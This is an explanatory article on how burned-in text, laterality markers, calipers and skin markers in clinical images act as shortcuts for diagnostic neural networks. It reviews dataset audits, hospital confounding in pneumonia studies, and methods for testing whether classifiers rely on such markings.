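# Text and annotations in clinical images as shortcuts for neural networks

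## How text and markings get into clinical images

Many clinical images show things that are not part of the patient. Radiographs carry letters for left and right, ultrasound frames carry measurements, and close-up photographs of moles often include a ruler or a line of surgical ink. An overlay is any such letter, number, symbol, ruler or drawn mark. Overlays help the people who read the images, and some protect patients. But a neural network, a program that learns to recognise disease from thousands of labelled examples, can learn to rely on a mark instead of the anatomy if the mark appears more often on images of sick patients.

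*Effectiveness of Deep Learning Algorithms to Determine Laterality in Radiographs* (Filice and Frantz, 2019) shows a radiograph of a left hand marked with a letter L. The letter is a piece of lead placed by the technologist who takes the radiograph. Lead blocks X-rays, so the letter appears bright in the image. On another radiograph in the paper, the marker also includes the technologist's initials.

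A laterality marker is a letter on a radiograph that identifies left or right. Radiographs need one because the body is nearly symmetrical, so an image of a knee or chest does not reliably show which side is which. *Determining the anatomical site in knee radiographs using deep learning* recounts the case of a premature baby with a collapsed lung whose radiograph had no side marker. Doctors opened the wrong side of the chest, and the baby died.

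### Where overlays come from

Some overlays are physical objects that lay in front of the detector or on the skin when the image was taken. Technologists use lead markers to show the position of the body as well as the side, as *Generalized Radiographic View Identification with Deep Learning* (Fang, Harris and colleagues, 2023) describes. A foot that bears weight looks so much like a resting foot that even experienced technologists may need the marker to tell the two views apart. In mammography, staff stick small X-ray-blocking shapes on the breast, such as a circle over a mole and a triangle over a lump they can feel. For skin photographs, *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images* (2022) lists rulers, surgical pen, patches, scraps of paper, dates and numbers.

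Scanners and workstations also write text into the image. Technologists can type the L or R at the workstation after the exposure, and in some departments this has become the norm. The recommended practice is to place a lead marker in the beam before the exposure, but *A clinical audit of anatomical side marker use* checked 400 radiographs in a children's imaging department and found a lead marker on 88 and a digital one on 289. Twenty-two had no definite marker and one had the wrong side. Workstations add words such as "portable", for a radiograph taken at the bedside, along with patient details and hospital codes. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, describe a chest radiograph with "D CLINO" in the top-left corner, probably Italian shorthand for "right" and "lying down". It comes from a public collection of COVID-19 images that clinical systems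 had stamped with patient identifiers, hospital labels and acquisition details.

Clinicians add their own marks while they read or measure images. A sonographer who finds a lump places calipers (small crosses joined by dotted lines) at its edges, and the machine prints the distance between them. Clinicians also add arrows, the name of the plane in view and small body diagrams.

The last group of markings is added after clinical use. Journals and textbooks add labelled arrows and captions. *MedQA-MM* (2026) screened images from medical exam questions for visible text, including titles, axis labels and source marks. Dataset builders also add marks. According to *Diagnostic Captioning* (2021), the makers of MIMIC-CXR, a public set of 377,110 chest radiographs from a Boston hospital, used character recognition to find identifying text and then turned every pixel around it black. This removed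 the text but left black rectangles, which are also overlays.

*In the Picture* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2025), a review of medical imaging datasets, groups text overlays and pen marks together as external influences on an image. Dividing them further by origin is more useful for predicting what a network may learn. A facility code depends on where the image was taken. Calipers show that a clinician thought something was worth measuring, and the triangle on a mammogram marks a lump that someone has already felt. Each can correlate with disease, but for different reasons.

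### The file header and the pixels

Hospitals store most images in a format called DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine). A DICOM file consists of a header followed by the pixels, a grid of brightness values. The header is a list of named fields that describe the patient, the examination and the machine. *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (2025) gives the tube current of a CT scan and the probe frequency of an ultrasound as examples.

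Software can delete the patient's name from an image file's header without changing the pixels. If the scanner has also drawn the name into the corner of the picture, that copy remains, because this "burned-in" text is part of the pixels. A technologist's lead L is in the pixels from the start, since it casts a shadow on the detector along with the hand. Fang and colleagues converted their training images from DICOM to PNG, an ordinary picture format, and shrank them to 299 by 299 pixels. Their network received no header data, but the technologists' markers were still in the pictures.

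Text can also be copied from the header into the pixels. *Towards Selection of Large Multimodal Models as Engines* (2025) describes a test set for privacy software that researchers built by exporting images from a standard DICOM viewer, which printed the header's contents over the picture. Anyone who saves an image from such a viewer can do the same by accident. Burned-in text is harder to remove than text in the header. In *Image deidentification in the XNAT ecosystem* (2025), a method that scored an estimated 99.81% in a de-identification contest fell short of a perfect score because it missed some burned-in patient details.

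The pixels may even be a better record of the side than the header. Filice and Frantz checked 4,619 examinations of arms and legs and found that 694 of them (15%) had no side anywhere in the header. In another 23, the header contradicted the lead marker on at least one image. Only 237 of the 15,405 images in those examinations (1.5%) lacked a readable marker, so a network that relied on the side could still have found it in almost every image after the header was deleted.

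### How common overlays are

At that hospital, at least, nearly every limb radiograph carries a mark. Audits of public datasets give lower figures for other kinds of image, and they also show whether the marks are spread evenly between sick and healthy patients.

The largest count covers EMBED, a set of 398,458 mammograms from Emory University. Schueppert, Glocker and Roschewitz (2024), in *Radio-opaque artefacts in digital mammography*, labelled 22,012 images by hand, trained a detector on part of them and ran it over the whole set, so the totals are estimates and the small percentages carry some error. Pewton and Yap (2022), in *Dark Corner on Skin Lesion Image Dataset*, inspected 9,810 skin images from the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), half of them melanomas. Pawłowska, Karwat and Żołek (2023), in *Letter to the Editor*, audited BUSI, a much-cited set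 of 780 breast ultrasound images. They removed duplicates, pictures of the armpit and other unsuitable cases, which left 529.

| Dataset | Overlay | Images with the finding | Other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBED mammograms | Triangular skin marker | 7,477 of 97,042 (7.7%) | 3,769 of 301,416 (1.3%) |
| EMBED mammograms | Circular skin marker | 7,148 of 97,042 (7.4%) | 31,698 of 301,416 (10.5%) |
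| ISIC skin images | Ruler or other measuring device | 1,164 of 4,905 (23.7%) | 932 of 4,905 (19.0%) |
| ISIC skin images | Clinical markings | 153 of 4,905 (3.1%) | 110 of 4,905 (2.2%) |
| BUSI ultrasound | Text, measurements or other annotation | 34 of 161 (21.1%) | 96 of 368 (26.1%) |

The "finding" is melanoma in the skin images and a malignant tumour in the ultrasound images. In EMBED, it is any result other than a normal screen, including benign changes.

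The triangle stands out because about two in three mammograms with one have an abnormal result, compared with one in four in the whole set. The gaps are small for the skin images. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models* (2020) similarly found modest correlations with malignancy for rulers, ink, patches and four other features, which were labelled by hand in 3,466 images.

The last column of the BUSI row combines benign lumps with normal breasts, so it doesn't show how much less often the normal images are annotated. Annotations appear on 31% of the usable benign images and only 7% of the normal ones. Pawłowska and colleagues counted measurement marks separately and found them on 96 benign images, 31 malignant images and no normal images, because a normal breast has nothing to measure. A network that has to separate lumps from normal tissue could get many of these images right by detecting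 the calipers.

### How a classifier learns from labels

An image classifier takes in an image's pixels and outputs a score for each diagnosis. Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network slides small pattern detectors across the image and stacks them in layers, so that later layers respond to larger and more complex shapes. A vision transformer cuts the image into squares and computes, layer by layer, how much each square should draw on every other. The one Muhumuza and Kalenzi studied divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 squares, so a letter in the corner can take up a square by itself.

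Either design starts with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets their values. In a typical example, described in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained a network to recognise pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, using CheXpert, a public set of 224,314 chest radiographs from Stanford. Software had extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' reports, so each image was labelled yes or no, with no indication of where the disease was. The researchers used up to 24,000 images, fed them in 32 at a time, and went through the training images ten times.

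After each batch, the training program computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong the scores were. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, this is usually cross-entropy. If the network gives the disease a probability p, the loss is −log p when the label is yes and −log(1 − p) when the label is no. For a diseased patient, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The program then calculates which small change to each weight would lower the average loss, and makes those changes.

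The formula contains only the score and the label, with no term for the lungs, the corner of the image, or what a radiologist would accept as a reason. If a facility code helps push p towards the label, training shifts the weights to respond to the code. Muhumuza and Kalenzi likewise argue that the loss does not discourage a model from reading hospital text as long as the text correlates with how common the disease is at each institution.

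A network may rely on an overlay rather than the anatomy even when both are in the picture. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, collects several explanations. Networks tend to learn whichever pattern is easiest, and to rely on an irrelevant feature when the relevant one is noisier. Printed letters are easy to learn and have little noise because they have the same shape every time and strong contrast, while early pneumonia is a faint haze that varies from patient to patient.

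The survey defines a spurious correlation as one between the label and a feature irrelevant to the intended task. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, and others come from how the data were collected, as in the survey's example of a photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of waterbirds. A facility code in a dataset pooled from several hospitals is similar. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not predict it reliably where people will use the model.

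Whether a laterality marker is relevant depends on the task. Filice and Frantz wanted a network that reports whether a radiograph shows a left or a right limb. Their heatmap, which shows the parts of the image that most influenced the output, highlighted the lead L. This was fine because they used the marker as their standard of truth. Fang and colleagues gave their network a similar task but wanted it to judge from the anatomy, so they were pleased when the heatmap for a right elbow highlighted the joint rather than the marker. In a network that diagnoses arthritis, a heatmap that highlighted the L would be a warning sign.

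A confounder is a factor linked both to how an image looks and to the prevalence of the disease, which is the share of images that show it. The hospital is the classic confounder because hospitals differ in prevalence and in their markers, fonts and scanners. A well-known example is a 2018 study of pneumonia in radiographs from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

### Measuring how well a classifier works

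The most common measure is the area under the curve (AUC). It is the probability that the model gives a random diseased case a higher score than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To act on a score, a clinic has to choose a threshold above which it treats an image as positive. Sensitivity is then the share of diseased cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it does not flag.

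Schueppert and colleagues' mammography experiment shows why a single overall performance figure is not enough. Their screening classifier had an AUC of 0.86 on the whole test set and 0.79 on images with triangular markers. They then applied one threshold to all images, set where overall sensitivity and specificity were equal. The classifier called images with triangles positive almost regardless of the true result, so specificity in that group fell sharply. A network that had learned to associate triangles with abnormal results would behave this way. But the researchers did not erase the triangles and rerun the images, so differences in the breasts themselves may explain part of the effect.

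*Shortcuts in Public Medical Image Datasets*, by Jiménez-Sánchez, Skovdal and colleagues, reports a related comparison. Their breast cancer classifier reached an AUC of 0.78, which fell to 0.682 when they removed the images that contained text. Here too, differences between patients could partly explain the drop, since removing images changes which patients are left in the test set.

An internal test, which uses unseen images from the hospitals that supplied the training data, is poor at exposing shortcuts. The same technologists and workstations marked the test images, so any link between mark and disease still holds. An external test uses images from other hospitals. The pneumothorax classifier trained on 24,000 CheXpert images had an AUC of 0.81 on other CheXpert images and 0.74 on radiographs from the NIH. A drop of that size is a reason to look for shortcuts, but differences in equipment,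 patients and labelling can also cause one. A good external result does not rule out shortcuts, because the second hospital may mark its images in similar ways.

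## How a hospital's markings come to predict disease

The hospital is a confounder because it affects both the markings on a radiograph and the chance that the patient is ill. A hospital that X-rays many people in their beds will see more pneumonia than an outpatient clinic does. When researchers pool images from the two places, a marking that identifies the hospital also helps predict pneumonia, although neither the marking nor the disease causes the other. Using another hospital's letter L when X-raying a patient could therefore change a network's score without any change in the patient's lungs.

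Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *When More is Less* that such a correlation has no predictive power inside either hospital. If every radiograph from a hospital carries the same code, the code cannot separate that hospital's sick patients from its healthy ones. Calipers, however, mark a lump, so they can predict disease within a single clinic.

### How well a marking predicts disease by itself

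Suppose a model ignores the anatomy. It gives a score of 1 to every image with a certain marking and 0 to every image without it. Let a be the share of diseased images that carry the marking, and b the share of healthy images that carry it. The AUC compares a random diseased image with a random healthy one, and there are four possible pairs:

| Diseased image | Healthy image | Share of pairs | Credit |
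|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | Unmarked | a(1 − b) | 1 |
| Marked | Marked | ab | ½ |
| Unmarked | Unmarked | (1 − a)(1 − b) | ½ |
| Unmarked | Marked | (1 − a)b | 0 |

Tied pairs earn half credit because the model could only guess between them. Multiplying each share by its credit and adding up gives

AUC = a(1 − b) + ½ab + ½(1 − a)(1 − b) = ½ + (a − b)/2.

Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, proves an equivalent result, that the AUC of any yes/no predictor is the average of its sensitivity (here a) and its specificity (here 1 − b). Without half credit for ties, the AUC would be only a(1 − b). Most software gives this credit, but Muschelli found one command in the statistics package Stata that doesn't and so reports the lower figure.

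When a marking alone is used to predict a finding, its AUC depends only on the difference between how often it appears on images with the finding and how often it appears on the others. In the EMBED mammograms, triangular skin markers appear on 7.7% of images with a finding and 1.3% of the others, so their AUC is about 0.53. This is close to chance because over 92% of the images with a finding have no triangle, even though an image with a triangle is much more likely than most to have a finding. A marking can therefore be a weak predictor over a whole dataset and still mislead a network on the images that carry it.

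A marking that identifies a hospital can appear on thousands of images and have a high AUC for disease. The extreme case is a dataset whose diseased images all come from one source and whose healthy images all come from another, as in some COVID-19 collections. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes this as close to the worst possible confounding. A marking found on every image from the first source and none from the second would have an AUC of 1.

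### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used a less extreme mixture of 158,323 frontal chest radiographs. Of these, 112,120 came from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labeled as showing pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

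The team gives two reasons for this gap. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable radiographs of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Mount Sinai's images were also labelled by a looser standard than those in the other two datasets. A language program trained on 405 hand-labelled reports marked an image positive whenever the radiologist had explicitly raised pneumonia as a possibility. The hospital therefore predicted both the state of the lungs and the labelling method, and a network can exploit either.

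The formula shows how much the hospital alone was worth. The test set held 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from the NIH. At the prevalences above, about 2,869 of the Mount Sinai images and 265 of the NIH images show pneumonia, which leaves 5,519 and 21,797 without it. Now imagine a marking that appears on every Mount Sinai image and on no NIH image:

- a = 2,869 / (2,869 + 265), or about 0.915
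- b = 5,519 / (5,519 + 21,797), or about 0.202
- AUC = ½ + (0.915 − 0.202)/2, or about 0.857

Zech and colleagues obtained 0.861 when they ranked the test images only by each hospital's prevalence, a comparison they added after outside review of their analysis. Their result differs slightly from the formula's because the prevalences of 34.2% and 1.2% are for the whole datasets, not the test images. The paper's accuracy figures imply that about 35.7% of the Mount Sinai test images were positive, and with that value the formula gives about 0.86.

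Real markers are less consistent than this imaginary one. If the marking were visible on only half of the Mount Sinai images, a and b would both halve and the AUC would fall to about 0.68, which is still a large gain over chance from detecting a letter.

### What the pneumonia networks scored

The team trained the same kind of convolutional network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together. No patient had images in both training and testing. Each row below shows one network's AUC on different test images.

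| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. The pooled figure is higher because it also counts pairs in which the two images come from different hospitals. By the prevalences above, about 73% of all pairs consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. A network can rank these pairs correctly by recognising the hospital, without using any information from the lungs.

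To estimate the size of this effect, suppose a network scored every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and within each hospital did exactly as well as the jointly trained network. It would correctly rank the 73% of pairs that match a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia against a healthy NIH patient. It would also be right on 80.5% of the pairs within Mount Sinai, which make up 18.5% of the total, and on 73.3% of the pairs within the NIH, which make up 6.7%. It would be wrong on the remaining 2% or so, which match an NIH patient with pneumonia against a healthy Mount Sinai patient. Its overall score would be 0.929, almost the same as the jointly trained network's 0.931.

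That agreement does not prove that the network ranked the images this way, since severely ill inpatients may also have lungs that look worse than those of NIH patients. But the network trained on Mount Sinai images alone did nearly as well as the joint network within each hospital (0.802 against 0.805, and 0.717 against 0.733), while scoring only 0.862 on the pooled set. Almost all of the joint network's advantage on the pooled set came from pairs of images from different hospitals.

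The joint network scored 0.815 at Indiana, where the difference between the two training hospitals could not help it. The 95% confidence interval is wide (0.745 to 0.885) because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia. This was still the best of the three Indiana results, so pooling may have improved the network, but the pooled test greatly overstated its performance. With a threshold that caught about 95% of pneumonia cases in each test set, the network correctly classified 71% of healthy images in the pooled set and 23% at Indiana.

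### Metal tokens and printed words

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which hospital each radiograph came from. It was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai, more than 99.9% in both cases. For Indiana images, it was right on 737 of 771, or 95.6%.

Heatmaps from this network highlighted the metal laterality marker, or token, in the corner of the image. Tokens often differed between hospitals, and the team writes that they made the source trivial to identify. But the network could also identify the source from other parts of the image. Its last layers divided each radiograph into 49 regions, and in a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. Every image had at least 21 such regions. Erasing the token would therefore have left other traces of the hospital,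 such as differences in image processing.

Those heatmaps show how a network recognised hospitals, but they don't show what a pneumonia network relied on. A blog post by Zech, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*, includes heatmaps from networks that predicted disease in NIH images. In one patient with an enlarged heart, the heart raised the score for that diagnosis, but so did the word "PORTABLE" and the laterality marker. In another, the area around the marker of a non-portable scanner lowered the score.

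In one of the pneumonia examples, a network gave a radiograph a predicted risk of 2.4%, twice the dataset average and higher than for 88% of the images. In the heatmap, the edges of the picture, the word "PORTABLE" and the laterality markers counted towards the diagnosis, while a patch in the upper right lung that might have been pneumonia counted against it. The examples were selected, and heatmaps only estimate influence, so they show that a network can respond to the text but not how often it does.

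The same can happen between departments of one hospital. Among Mount Sinai's portable radiographs, 41.1% of those from inpatient wards were positive for pneumonia, compared with 32.8% from the emergency department. A network correctly identified the department for all 5,805 ward images and all 449 emergency images in the test set. The researchers found out why when they later looked through the images by hand. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm. The archive stored the Fujifilm images with black and white reversed and with distinctive text indicating the side of the body and the use of a portable scanner.

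Even perfect recognition of the department would do little to help a network predict disease. With 28,841 ward images and 2,235 emergency images at those prevalences, a marking that identified the ward would have an AUC of only about 0.51, because the prevalences are too close and nearly all the images come from wards. The department cue could bias the scores of emergency patients, but it could not have inflated the overall result as the difference between hospitals did. The test also does not show whether the network used the text, because the reversed colours would have been enough to identify the department.

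### Changing the prevalence on purpose

So far, the evidence for the causal chain comes from comparing hospitals that differ in many ways. Zech and colleagues also ran an experiment that directly varied the link between hospital and disease. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, each with half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. The overall prevalence of pneumonia was 5% in every set and equal for men and women, but the proportion of cases from each hospital varied.

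They trained a new network on part of each set, then tested it on held-out patients from the same set and on the Indiana images. The study's preprint, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), lists the results by cohort. The fourth column of the table below shows the formula's result for a marking that identifies the hospital perfectly.

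| Cohort | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Internal AUC | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai severe | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.758 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| Mount Sinai mild | 9% | 1% | 0.711 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| Balanced | 5% | 5% | 0.500 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| NIH mild | 1% | 9% | 0.711 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| NIH severe | 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.758 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

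When both hospitals had the same prevalence, the internal and external results were nearly equal. As the prevalences moved apart in either direction, the internal AUC rose and the AUC at Indiana fell. In the most extreme Mount Sinai cohort, the internal AUC was 0.258 higher than the AUC at Indiana.

This isolates the cause because all five sets have the same hospitals, scanners, tokens, printed text, number of images and overall prevalence, and the network design is the same too. If networks scored higher on internal tests only because those images were cleaner or more familiar, the balanced network would have had the same advantage, but it had almost none.

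The source of the pneumonia cases changed along with the correlation. Nearly all the cases in the "Mount Sinai severe" set came from Mount Sinai, where the labels were looser and the patients sicker, and these cases may be easier or harder to recognise than NIH cases. This could explain why the internal results are higher on the Mount Sinai side of the table than on the NIH side, but it cannot easily explain why both sides are higher than the balanced set in the middle.

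The Indiana figures are imprecise, and their confidence intervals overlap (0.552 to 0.730 for the 0.641, and 0.645 to 0.819 for the 0.732). Stronger evidence comes from the internal gain and from the four unbalanced networks, each of which did significantly worse at Indiana than on its own internal test. The experiment shows only that networks used the hospital an image came from as a shortcut. It did not separate the effect of the tokens and text from that of everything else that differed between the two sources, which would require changing the overlays themselves.

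### When adding a hospital makes a network worse

In the pneumonia study, pooling inflated the test result, but the pooled network still performed best at Indiana. Compton and colleagues looked for cases in which pooling does harm. They used four public collections of chest radiographs (MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, the NIH set and PadChest, from Spain) and nine labels. In each of 108 comparisons, they trained one network on images from a single hospital and another on images from that hospital and a second one, then tested both on images from both hospitals.

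The researchers divided the test images into four groups, the diseased and healthy images from each hospital, and measured performance by the accuracy in the worst group rather than by AUC. Adding the second hospital's images to the training data lowered this accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%), even though half of the test came from that hospital.

According to the labels, the prevalence of pneumonia is 6.8% in MIMIC-CXR and 1.3% in the NIH set. A network that guessed "pneumonia" for every MIMIC-CXR patient and "healthy" for every NIH patient would be right about sick MIMIC-CXR patients and healthy NIH patients, and wrong about everyone else. If a network relies on identifying the hospital, its accuracy should therefore rise in the first two groups and fall in the others. Compton and colleagues found this pattern in 37 of the 47 comparisons in which pooling did harm. Better use of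 the anatomy should not lower accuracy in any group.

The harm also depended on the disease. Extra data nearly always helped the networks recognise an enlarged heart but often made them worse at recognising pneumonia, though the prevalence of both varied widely between hospitals. Compton and colleagues suggest that knowing the hospital helps a network more with pneumonia because pneumonia is harder to see. Zech's blog post reports a similar impression from its heatmaps.

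Balancing disease prevalence between the two hospitals, by discarding healthy images from the one with less disease, improved performance on the worst group in 45 of the 47 harmful cases. This fits the explanation, since balancing leaves the markings in place and removes only their link with the label. In 12 of those 45 cases, however, training on the balanced pair of hospitals still did no better than training on the single one.

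### Why a random split hides the problem

Researchers usually test a network on images set aside at random before training. When the data are pooled from several hospitals, a random split gives each hospital about the same share of the training and test sets. If a marking appears on 91% of diseased images and 20% of healthy ones in the training set, it will appear on about 91% and 20% in the test set too. The shortcut therefore produces about the same AUC in testing as in training, so the test can't separate it from skill at recognizing disease.

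Putting all of a patient's images in either the training or the test set stops a network from recognising patients it has already seen, but the network can still rely on the hospital's marker, which also appears in the corner of new patients' images. A larger test set from the same hospital only gives a more precise estimate of an inflated score.

Cross-validation repeats the split several times, so that every image is used for testing once. In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024) explain that this has the same flaw as a single split, because biases from how hospitals acquire their data are spread equally over all the parts. One of their networks, trained on both MIMIC-CXR and NIH radiographs, had an AUC of 0.85 on held-out images from those two sources and 0.69 on images from a third, CheXpert. Some of that drop may reflect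 different patients and labels rather than shortcuts.

The alternative is to hold out a whole hospital. In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches on 103,438 electrocardiograms from five sources. They treated one source as the "new hospital" and used the other four to predict how well a model would do there. With random splits of the four, the predicted AUC was too high by 0.04 to 0.11 on average, depending on the type of model. When they held out each of the four sources in turn, the average error was between −0.03 and 0.004. Single predictions could still be far off, as there were only five sources. The recordings were voltage traces with no letters printed on them, so the flaw in random splits is not specific to overlays.

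A random split can still be informative if researchers report each hospital separately. In the pneumonia study, the figures of 0.733 and 0.805 came from the same test images as the 0.931, so the gap was visible without the images from Indiana. But a breakdown by hospital will miss a marking that predicts disease within each hospital, and holding out a hospital may miss it too. The word "PORTABLE" is likely to be such a marking. Clinicians everywhere order bedside radiographs for patients too sick to get up, so a network that relies on the word could pass an external test while adding little to what the ordering clinician already knew.

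## Testing whether a model relies on the text

Researchers test how much of a hospital shortcut comes from printed text by altering the markings or comparing images that differ in them. One test is seldom enough, because a network can fail to use an informative marking or use one it does not need.

### Training on the markings alone, and without them

Paul Yi of the University of Maryland and his collaborators tried both on 40,561 radiographs of the arm and hand from MURA, a public Stanford dataset, in a study published online in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* in 2021. According to Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels*, they trained three convolutional networks of the same design to separate normal from abnormal radiographs. One network received the original images, another received the images with a black box over the labels (side markers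 and technologists' initials), and the third received only the labels.

The labels-only network had an AUC of 0.638. Since its images contained no anatomy, everything above 0.5 came from the labels. By the formula in the previous section, a single marking would give this AUC if it were on 27.6 percentage points more of the abnormal images than of the normal ones. The result does not identify which aspect of the label the network used, such as the letter, the initials or the style of the marker, and Yi's team could conclude only that some labels were more associated with abnormalities than others. It also does not show that a network would use the labels if its images included the bones.

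Covering the labels and retraining measures how well a network can do without them. Here the AUC rose slightly, from 0.844 with the labels visible to 0.857 with them covered (p = .02). Yet a radiologist found that 89% of 500 heatmaps from the network trained on the original images emphasised the labels. A network can therefore attend to a marking that does not improve its performance. The labels may have mostly repeated information visible in the bones, while chance patterns in them caused errors on new images.

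Anyone who had compared only the two AUCs would have decided that the labels did not matter. The network trained on the original images could still fail at a hospital with different labels. Murphy, in *X-ray markers may skew AI's ability to interpret extremity radiographs*, quotes the team's advice to record such markings when assembling a dataset and to consider covering them during training. (A later section explains how to cover them.)

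Researchers can cover only the markings they know about. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, avoided this problem by blacking out the lungs instead. They used 93,203 chest radiographs from the Spanish PadChest collection and trained networks to recognise five conditions from the rest of the image. Even with a black rectangle over the whole lung area, the lowest AUC among the five conditions was 0.74, for pneumonia. A simple statistical model that used only birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.60 for pneumonia, so the rest of the image held information beyond those three facts.

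The team also took networks trained on whole radiographs and tested them on masked ones. These networks did better on images without lungs than on images of only the lungs. That is worrying, but it does not show that the networks relied on text, because the area outside the lungs also contains the heart, the ribs and any tubes, and fluid around the lungs can extend beyond the mask. The same procedure gave a more reassuring result for glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from the optic disc at the back of the eye. Networks trained and tested without the disc had AUCs of 0.58 or 0.44, depending on the shape of the mask, while networks given only the disc reached 0.78.

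A related method tests a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic network on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses "shortcut detectives", networks that each respond to one property of an image, such as its sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate the diseased images from the healthy ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. The paper reports sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 radiographs, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A detective can find only the kind of shortcut it was trained for, so the three datasets could still contain others.

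### Swapping the markers between two images

A researcher can test an existing network by swapping the markers between a diseased and a healthy image and measuring how much the scores change. This leaves the network's weights unchanged, whereas retraining produces a new network that may work differently.

Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington did this in an audit of COVID-19 classifiers published in 2021. Most developers had released instructions for building their networks instead of the networks themselves. The team therefore built a representative network, made small changes to it, and audited hundreds of models on thousands of radiographs, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. As was common, the main training set combined COVID-19 images from publications and websites with negative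 images from the NIH.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports the effect of swapping markers between one positive and one negative radiograph. The effect is given as a change in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of disease to the probability of no disease. The marker from the positive image raised the negative image's log-odds by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. An increase of that size would raise a predicted risk of 0.1% to 99.9%. The marker from the negative image lowered the positive image's log-odds by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280.

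Pasting anything into a radiograph creates an unnatural edge that could itself affect the network's output, so the team also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size as a control. According to the reported p-values, none of the random patches lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score more than the marker did.

This is strong evidence that the marker itself affected the output, though the figures come from one pair of images. The same method also revealed a cue unrelated to text. The shoulders tended to be at the top edge of the COVID-19 images, and moving a healthy patient's shoulders there raised the log-odds by 6.57.

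### Generating an image that flips the prediction

A swap can test only a feature that someone has thought of. To look for others, the Washington team trained a pair of image-generating networks on the same data. One learned to alter negative radiographs so that a checking network could not distinguish them from positive ones, and the other did the reverse. To discourage needless changes, the training also penalised differences between an original radiograph and the version that had passed through both networks.

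The generators often added or removed laterality markers and annotations, and changed the brightness of the image borders. They also made the lungs denser or clearer, which is a medically sensible change. The audited classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the opposite class.

The flip shows that the alterations together include most of what the classifiers relied on. It does not show which alteration was responsible, since the lungs and the letters changed at the same time. The generators learned the differences between the two groups of images, and a given classifier may not use all of them, so each edit is best treated as a possible cause and tested separately with swaps.

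### Comparing groups of images and hospitals

The simplest test compares a network's results on test images with the marking and those without it. This requires no editing or retraining, but the patients in the two groups may differ, as they did for mammograms with and without triangular skin markers. Studies of skin images can avoid this problem by comparing the same lesion with and without a marking. The comparison is also impossible when one group is empty. For example, no normal breast in the BUSI ultrasound set has measurement marks, so the set cannot be used to test how a network would score a normal breast with them.

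Splitting the images by diagnosis as well makes the comparison more informative. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, trained a network to detect fluid around the lungs on 10,000 CheXpert radiographs, chosen so that all but 50 showed either a woman with fluid or a man without it. On a test set without this link between sex and disease, the network's accuracy averaged 66% over diseased and healthy patients but was only 26% in the worst of the four combinations of sex and diagnosis. An accuracy well below half suggests that the shortcut was pushing the network towards the wrong answer.

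The Washington classifiers lost half of their predictive performance on radiographs from a different source, and the team looked for explanations other than shortcuts. Performance dropped similarly for simpler models, including a logistic regression. The drop also remained when the team counted an external image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it. Janizek told Physics World that the choice of architecture had limited impact and that collecting better data had a sizeable impact.

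Even the remaining performance did not come entirely from medical features. The difference in shoulder position was present in both sources, and networks could recognise the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both. The team concluded that only a minority of the classifiers' performance came from signs of the disease.

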